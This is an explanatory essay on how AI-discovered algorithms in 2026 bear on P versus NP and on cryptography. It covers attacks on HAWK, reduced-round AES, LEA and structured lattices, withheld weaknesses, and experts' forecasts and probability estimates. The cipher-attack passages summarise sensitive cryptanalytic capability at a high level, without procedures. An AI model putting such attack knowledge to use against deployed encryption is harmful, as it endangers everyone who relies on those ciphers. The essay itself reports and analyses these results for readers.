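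Both problems were already in P, and no cipher in common use depends on them. Theorists' reasons for believing the conjectures matter more here. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on Computational Complexity, Gasarch published the reasons he had written down two years earlier. Many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, though he did not count this as mathematical evidence. He found the argument for P ≠ NP more compelling, because a fast algorithm for 3SAT would give one for every problem in NP. He wished for a comparable theorem behind 3SUM, shortest paths and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but doubted one was possible. All three conjectures were later refuted in the same month.

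Gasarch suggests replacing the 3SUM conjecture with a weaker one, that no algorithm solves 3SUM in substantially fewer than n^1.5 steps. He adds that the weaker conjecture may last only until an AI finds an algorithm that takes n^1.499999 steps.

### HAWK and seven-round AES

The July results concern particular schemes. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers cannot forge, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an unused symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but not that anyone could find one.

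For the small HAWK-256 version, the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, and larger versions remain impractical to break. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its original security, which would remove much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it the next day. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher guiding it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices. Anyone can check the result by running the code.

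AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, scrambles its input in repeated rounds. The version with 128-bit keys has ten rounds, and cryptographers study shortened versions to see how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview removed one guess from the best attack on seven rounds, making the attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take 1.3 million years at 10¹⁸ messages a second.

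Nobody can run an attack of that size to test it. The model found the attack in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

The model made a much larger advance against LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. The model's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. It does not extend to all 24 rounds.

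### The quantum attack on structured lattices

The published result that comes closest to ciphers in use is a quantum algorithm that Anthropic released on 30 November. It concerns the lattice schemes that governments and companies are adopting to replace RSA. These schemes hide a secret in noisy equations whose coefficients form a large square grid of numbers.

In an unstructured scheme, every entry in the grid is independent. In a structured one, the grid consists of k × k blocks, each with n rows and n columns. Each row of a block is the previous row shifted by one place, with a sign change where it wraps around, so one row determines the whole block. The smallest version of ML-KEM, the main US standard for exchanging keys, has n = 256 and k = 2, so 1,024 numbers are enough to describe all 262,144 entries in the grid. This structure saves space and time, but it also gives an attacker a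 pattern to look for.

Anthropic's algorithm exploits the pattern, which the best practical attacks before it ignored. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), gives the running time as n^(O(log n)) for fixed rank k. This is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

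Since n^(log n) equals 2^((log n)²), doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the attack's exponent from 64 to 81, or by about 27%. The same change would double the exponent of an attack that takes exponential time. Designers who increased n to make a scheme safer would therefore gain much less against a quantum attacker than they had expected.

ML-KEM instead keeps n at 256 and reaches higher security levels by increasing k. For general k, the attack's running time is n^(poly(k) log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in k, so it still grows exponentially as k increases. ML-DSA, the matching signature standard, has the same design. FN-DSA, another signature scheme, uses n = 512 or 1,024, but Keegan Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack needs far larger values than any of the standards use.

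Anthropic had given the results to CIRG, a group of cryptographers, two weeks before publication. The group used AI models to improve the attack and estimate how much computation it needs, and concluded that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. At n = 256, n^(log n) is only 2⁶⁴, so the part of the exponent that depends on k and the hidden constants must together multiply the exponent 64 by well over 15. Older attacks on the same standards need far less computation, though still too much to carry out.

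The danger is that the attack will be improved. Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that these structured problems could no longer be assumed to be hard for quantum computers, and that bad constants "can be and very often are improved". After seeing the paper, he added that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can find a more efficient way to increase the rank, as quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. CIRG expects better versions of the attack soon, but does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic said that the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

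In the same work, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for their security. Aaronson had asked years earlier why the standards did not simply use unstructured lattices, despite the larger keys they need.

Web browsers, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM, and neither Ryan nor CIRG advises them to stop. Breaking the systems that ML-KEM replaces would take a much smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires. CIRG recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes that rest on different mathematical problems, so that one discovery does not break both.

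### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. After a briefing from the US government, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

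The companies did not name the algorithms or release their methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much computation an attack would take, or whether that amount grows polynomially or only more slowly than before. The exemption for the new standards would be consistent with a weakness in older public-key systems, such as RSA or elliptic curves, but the companies have not said so.

An Axios article of 6 December, reposted by interstice (2026) as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the US National Security Agency that their work on the mathematics behind encryption was advancing much faster than expected. According to Axios, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, but Axios could not establish whether all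 of them did.

### VP ≠ VNP

AI systems have also proved that some computations are hard. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1970s conjecture about computing with only addition and multiplication.

The conjecture was that no circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent, a formula that looks almost the same as the determinant. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both add up products that take one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. Those signs allow cancellations that make the determinant easy to compute.

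Anthropic proved that the circuit needs at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) gates for an n × n grid, and OpenAI proved exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). Any fixed power of n is exp(c log n) for some constant c, so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but they do so slowly. If the hidden constant is 1, Anthropic's bound at n = 1,000 is about 500,000 gates, which is less than n². The best known circuits have about 2ⁿ gates, which is about 10³⁰¹ for the same n. Aaronson notes that both proofs come with Lean versions and bypass the research programme Ketan Mulmuley built to attack this question.

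Proving P ≠ NP would take much more than a limit on circuits that only add and multiply, because an ordinary program can also inspect individual bits and choose its next step accordingly. The permanent is also a counting problem. If the grid records which workers can do which jobs, with a 1 for yes and a 0 for no, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. Finding one such assignment is easy, so a proof that counting them is hard does not show that finding one is hard. Neither that proof nor a proof that P ≠ NP would supply the hard random instances that cryptography needs.

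### Which assumptions gave way

The three refuted conjectures were all very precise. Reducing the exponent by 0.0008 disproved the one about 3SUM, though the problem remained almost as hard as before. The belief that one-way functions exist is much less fragile, because only a polynomial-time attack could refute it. The refutations show that decades of failed attempts by experts are weak evidence about exact growth rates, but they are less informative about whether a problem is hard at all.

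The most important cryptographic attacks exploited algebraic structure, namely a symmetry in HAWK's lattice and the repeating blocks in module lattices. Unstructured lattices and full-round AES held up. This fits the view that structure is the main source of danger, but a few cases from one company cannot establish it.

The record also leaves out most of the failures. Fortnow points out that the model behind OpenAI's October release solved under 10% of the problems it received. No comparable figure exists for ciphers. CIRG has asked the laboratories to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort each attempt took. Without this information, nobody can tell whether a cipher missing from the list withstood a long attack or was never attacked.

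Even a published report that an AI system found no attack might be weak evidence that none exists. In Anthropic's first runs on AES, Claude concluded that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher. A researcher told it to look for new ideas and not to change the target, and it found the seven-round attack a few days later.

Theoretical gains can also improve quickly without becoming useful. Four days after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, Majdoddin, working with Claude models, had lowered the size at which the new algorithm overtakes older ones. For formulas with equal numbers of clauses and variables, it dropped from 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420, which is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates that no algorithm with the same grid-like design can overtake the older ones below about 2^6,000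 variables.

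## What complexity theorists expect, and where they disagree

Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, and some argue that this limits what any mind or machine can do. After the results of autumn 2026, they disagree about how soon a proof might come and how much of today's cryptography will survive.

### Hardness as a law of physics

In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Aaronson proposed a physical principle that no device can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, comparable to the second law of thermodynamics or the ban on faster-than-light signals. This principle is stronger than P ≠ NP, which concerns only ordinary computers, because it also covers quantum computers and any other machine that physics might allow.

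Aaronson reviewed the candidates for such a machine. One was soap film, which some people had claimed finds the shortest network connecting a set of pegs, an NP-hard problem. He dipped two glass plates joined by pegs into soapy water, and the film sometimes settled into a longer network. Another candidate came from Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd, who had shown that a quantum computer could solve NP-complete problems quickly if the equations of quantum mechanics were slightly nonlinear. Aaronson counts this result as a reason to doubt that the equations are nonlinear, much as physicists distrust a theory that permits perpetual motion. He covered the same material in a 2019 talk, *NP-complete Problems and Physics*.

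His essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that a useful claim about what machines cannot do has to be about efficiency. In principle, a machine could hold any conversation of limited length by looking up each reply in a giant table, but the table would not fit in the observable universe. Similarly, someone who knows the rules of arithmetic does not automatically know the factors of every number, and a superintelligence that knew every axiom of mathematics would still need time to work out what follows from them.

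If Aaronson's principle is right, no intelligence will ever build a device that quickly solves every 3SAT formula. RSA would still be at risk, because nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, and a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could factor large numbers without violating the principle.

### Why Aaronson believes P ≠ NP

Aaronson (2017) argues that P ≠ NP is probably both true and provable. One of his reasons is that algorithms and hardness proofs keep stopping at the same point. A clause with three different variables fails under only one of their eight possible settings, so a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of such clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even when all the clauses can be satisfied at once. If P = NP, better algorithms exist, and decades of work on algorithms stopped at exactly this number by coincidence.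 Aaronson compares the boundary to an invisible electric fence. The Max-Cut limit of 0.878, which AI established in October 2026, is another example of such a boundary.

Aaronson's older post *Reasons to believe* lists other surprising things that would be true if P = NP. For example, NP would equal coNP, so every "no" answer to an NP problem would have a short proof. The post also points out that P is provably smaller than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. NP and then PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, lie between them, so at least one of the three steps from P to EXP must be a real increase. This makes a separation between P and NP look less strange, but the real increase could be at either of the other steps.

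None of these reasons depends on exactly how long 3SAT takes, so refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't undermine them. But they don't directly support cryptography, because they are all consistent with Pessiland, the hypothetical world where P ≠ NP but no one-way functions exist.

### Branwen's objection

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that we can infer little from complexity limits about how powerful an AI could become. The opposing view is that extra intelligence soon brings little further benefit if most important problems are like the travelling salesman problem. The best exact methods for that problem take about 2ⁿ steps for n cities, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more cities.

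Branwen replies that the exponential running time applies to finding perfect answers on the worst inputs, and an agent seldom needs either. A delivery company can accept a route 1% longer than the best one, and when the cities lie on a flat map, polynomial-time methods can guarantee a route that close. The company could also open a second depot and avoid the original problem. Complexity theory leaves out constant factors, but they can matter a lot between rivals, and a small advantage can be very valuable if the winner takes everything.

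Aaronson and Branwen can both be right, since Branwen argues that a machine might not need to do what Aaronson says no machine can do. Branwen's argument applies less well to cryptography, because an almost correct key is useless. If an attacker who can only guess gets a computer a million times faster, the user can cancel the gain by adding 20 bits to the key. The argument matters more where a cipher is weaker than its designers think, or where an attacker can steal the key instead.

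### Aaronson's statements in November 2026

In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, written around 2011, Aaronson could not say whether a proof of P ≠ NP would take decades, centuries or millennia. He wondered whether "superintelligent cyborgs" would find one if humans did not.

On 24 November 2026, Aaronson wrote that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP had raised it to 96%. He thought a proof of P ≠ NP might follow soon, but he would not guess whether that meant the next day or the next year.

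That evening OpenAI released a proof about matrix multiplication. The school method for multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps. Faster methods had brought the exponent down to 2.25 by October, and the new proof showed that it can go no lower. Gasarch writes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had never imagined anyone would prove 2.25 optimal. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had not expected any lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, and that he now felt, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

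In the same post he predicted that some of the algorithms AI discovers will break ciphers in use. Several reliable sources had made him virtually certain that the AI companies were holding back at least one major cryptographic result, but he was much less sure what it was.

Two days later Aaronson published a satirical dialogue with an invented financial journalist. In it, he says he has specific information that the companies will soon release a major result on breaking ciphers, and that it poses no imminent danger to any system in use. He has also heard rumours of attacks that would be dangerous. He has no specific information about these attacks, but he takes the rumours seriously because earlier ones about mathematical breakthroughs turned out to be true. In his own judgement, it would be "astonishing" good luck if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians unscathed.

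Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices came out three days later and fits his description of the first result. On 5 December the companies confirmed that they were holding back other weaknesses, but nothing public yet matches the most alarming rumours.

Aaronson's remark about luck is a fairly modest claim, because it covers every protocol at once. If ten unrelated schemes each had an 80% chance of surviving, the chance that all ten survived would be about 11%, although a user of any one of them would probably be safe.

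### Fortnow and the missing techniques

Fortnow is even more confident than Aaronson that P ≠ NP, but on 3 December he wrote on Computational Complexity that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". He compares using language models on the problem to many cavemen working together to reach the moon.

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives a technical reason why a method that proves limits on algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply, may fail against ordinary computation. Some questions are easier to answer for algebraic circuits than for ordinary ones. For example, one can test whether an algebraic circuit always outputs zero by giving it random numbers. If the circuit computes a nonzero polynomial of degree 100, and each input is a random whole number from 1 to a million, the chance of getting zero is at most 1 in 10,000. This kind of test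 fails for 3SAT, because a formula with 300 variables may have just one solution, which a random assignment finds with probability 1 in 2³⁰⁰. The same objection applies to the matrix multiplication result that impressed Aaronson, which also concerns algebraic circuits.

A reader named Patrick objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow would have to be confident that humans could not settle the question in centuries. Patrick cited the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Proving it meant ruling out any denser arrangement, which might once have looked hopeless, but mathematicians eventually did it.

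Fortnow's own forecasts are a reason for caution. His 2022 essay *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* described AI filling in the details of his informal proofs as a distant dream. In November 2026 he admitted on the Computational Complexity blog that he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. He no longer predicts what AI will prove next, except that he still thinks P versus NP needs techniques AI won't invent on its own.

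In his 2022 essay, Fortnow argued mainly that machine learning was bringing the world towards "Optiland", where people get most of the benefits of P = NP and keep their cryptography. Learning programs do well when data contain patterns, and a good cipher's output has none that an efficient program can find. But in the attacks of 2026, AI systems studied the mathematics of the schemes, as a human cryptographer would, instead of training on encrypted messages. The lack of detectable patterns in a cipher's output gives less protection against that kind of attack.

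He would prefer P = NP with a practical algorithm, because it could help cure diseases and solve many other problems. Gasarch replied that civilization would first have to get through a period of broken cryptography, and doubted it would come out in good shape.

### Knuth's unknown algorithm

Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, suspects that P = NP. In Gasarch's *The P=?NP Poll* (2002), he predicted that someone would prove that a polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT exists, but that no one would ever learn its running time.

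Mathematicians have proved that some problems have fast algorithms that nobody can write down. Some families of networks keep their defining property when parts are deleted or linked nodes are merged, such as the networks that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that every such family has a finite list of forbidden patterns, and that an algorithm can check for each pattern in polynomial time. The list for drawings without crossings has two patterns. For many other families, nobody knows the list, so nobody can write down the algorithm. Knuth gives this example in Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, which reports a third poll from 2019.

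In a 2014 interview, Knuth argued that for some enormous number M, so many algorithms run in n^M steps that it is hard to believe that none of them solves 3SAT. But their number alone is weak evidence that one does, because for any fixed M, these algorithms can compute only a tiny fraction of the possible yes-or-no functions on long enough inputs.

If Knuth is right that P = NP, no cipher with a short reusable key is asymptotically secure. But nobody would know the exponent or the constant factor in the running time, so a proof would give no reason to think that anyone could break a 256-bit key.

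### What cryptographers expect to survive

Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the complexity-theoretic foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, says that on present evidence those foundations are not crumbling. She wants cryptographers to choose key sizes that leave a margin for further improvements in AI attacks. She also wants companies to be careful about disclosing attacks but not to slow the research, because adversaries could make the same discoveries.

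Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. Most practical homomorphic schemes use structured lattices, so her company has a stake in how people judge the recent attack.

Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, also sees no immediate threat, but thinks the patterns in structured lattices make them more vulnerable to AI attacks. He recommends adding schemes based on hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints and have less structure. His company, StarkWare, builds on STARKs, a hash-based proof system he helped invent, so he would benefit if others followed this advice.

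The reasoning does not depend on his company, though. Cook (2026), a mathematical consultant, prefers the same kind of function in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, quoting an old description of cryptography as "a mixture of mathematics and muddle". RSA and lattice schemes give an attacker more mathematics to use than AES and the hash function SHA-256, which contain a lot of muddle. Cook also doubted that the AI companies had broken public-key cryptography, because confirming a conjecture takes less creativity than finding an attack. But AI had already found the HAWK attack in July and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, and both required new algorithms.

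Hash functions can replace only some of what lattices do. To sign a single bit, a person can choose two secrets and publish the hash of each, then reveal the first secret for 0 or the second for 1. A forger would have to run the hash function backwards. Larger schemes extend this idea to whole messages. But nobody knows how to use an ordinary hash function to let strangers agree on a secret while forcing an eavesdropper to do much more than the square of their work, which is what Merkle's scheme achieves. A hash-based scheme could therefore replace ML-DSA, the lattice standard for signatures, but not ML-KEM, the lattice standard for exchanging keys.

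The cryptographer Matthew Green was more hopeful in July 2026. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he says there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking ciphers, because the world is still choosing replacements for RSA and elliptic curves. In the best case, cryptographers would gain confidence in the problems that AI fails to break. He makes exceptions for the possibilities that AI breaks all the hard problems or that we live in Minicrypt, where public-key cryptography is impossible.

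How much confidence a scheme gains by surviving an AI search depends on how good the search was. Suppose a scheme has a 10% chance of hiding a serious weakness. If the search would find half of such weaknesses and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If it would find only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 9%. Nobody outside the companies knows which detection rate is closer to the truth. Green was also writing four months before the attack on structured lattices, which concerned a type of scheme already in use.

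### How far to trust the experts

Gasarch polled theorists three times on whether P = NP. Lipton (2024), in *Guess Which Way?*, takes the results to show growing confidence that P ≠ NP, because the share of respondents who held that view rose from 61% to 83% and then 88%.

| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP among those choosing a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 87% |
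| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% |

Most of that rise comes from people who had not chosen a side. In 2002, 22 people gave no opinion. Gasarch's 2019 online form pushed people towards yes or no, and everyone picked one. Among those who chose a side, the split hardly changed.

The polls also don't measure how sure respondents are of their answers. Gasarch reports that in 2019, 99% of respondents who had thought seriously about the problem answered P ≠ NP. Someone who was 60% sure would have given the same answer as someone who was 99% sure.

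In 2018, Ryan Williams, who has worked on both fast algorithms and lower bounds, published estimates of an 80% chance that P ≠ NP (Lipton 2019, *predicting when pnp is resolved*) and about a 70% chance that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. One of his reasons was that theorists had found many more surprising algorithms than proofs of hardness. Fortnow, on Computational Complexity (2018), called the implied 20% chance that P = NP "nearly 20% too high". Fortnow argued that the imbalance is no evidence that P = NP, because finding an algorithm takes only one good idea, while a hardness proof has to rule out infinitely many algorithms.

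Taken literally, Williams's figures imply that refuting the hypothesis would lower the probability that P ≠ NP from 80% to about 33%. Out of 100 equally likely possibilities, the hypothesis is true in 70, P = NP is true in 20, and in the other 10 P ≠ NP but the hypothesis is false. A refutation eliminates the first 70, which leaves P ≠ NP true in 10 of the remaining 30.

Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP fell by only two points, as his estimate for P = NP rose from 3% to 5%. If he was updating on the refutation alone, he must already have thought the hypothesis 60% likely to be false. He may instead have given weight to how small the improvement was, since the new algorithm is still very far from polynomial time. Williams had warned, in a passage quoted on Stack Exchange, that his own figures were "nothing too rigorous" and that their order mattered more, so estimates like these are better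 for ranking beliefs than for calculating probabilities.

Theorists also disagreed about how widely their colleagues accepted the hypothesis. Gasarch wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that it was widely believed, but according to the abstract of the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, there was no consensus. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, a 2016 post on the same blog, Fortnow said nobody could be completely confident in a stronger version of the hypothesis or in the Unique Games Conjecture, but he thought a disproof of either was unlikely in the near future. Ten years later, AI had refuted the stronger hypothesis and proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

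Experts have also underestimated hardness. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2, although he saw no strong argument for it. The true value is 2.25. *our thoughts on pnp* (Lipton, 2020) suggests that the field may have guessed wrong about P versus NP too, and points out that people resolved many conjectures only once they worked on the side that turned out to be true.

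In the 2019 poll, only 62% of the experts thought factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm, while 31% thought it has one. Of the 89 people who believed P ≠ NP and answered a question about NP ∩ coNP, 19 thought every problem in that class is in P. If those 19 are right, RSA and all the lattice schemes that Barak surveyed are asymptotically insecure, even though P ≠ NP.

One respondent, Tom Wong, thought a fast factoring algorithm was unlikely because so many people had looked for one. Theorists had the same kind of evidence for the 3SUM conjecture. Peter Shor, who found the quantum algorithm for factoring, saw no real reason why factoring should not be in P.
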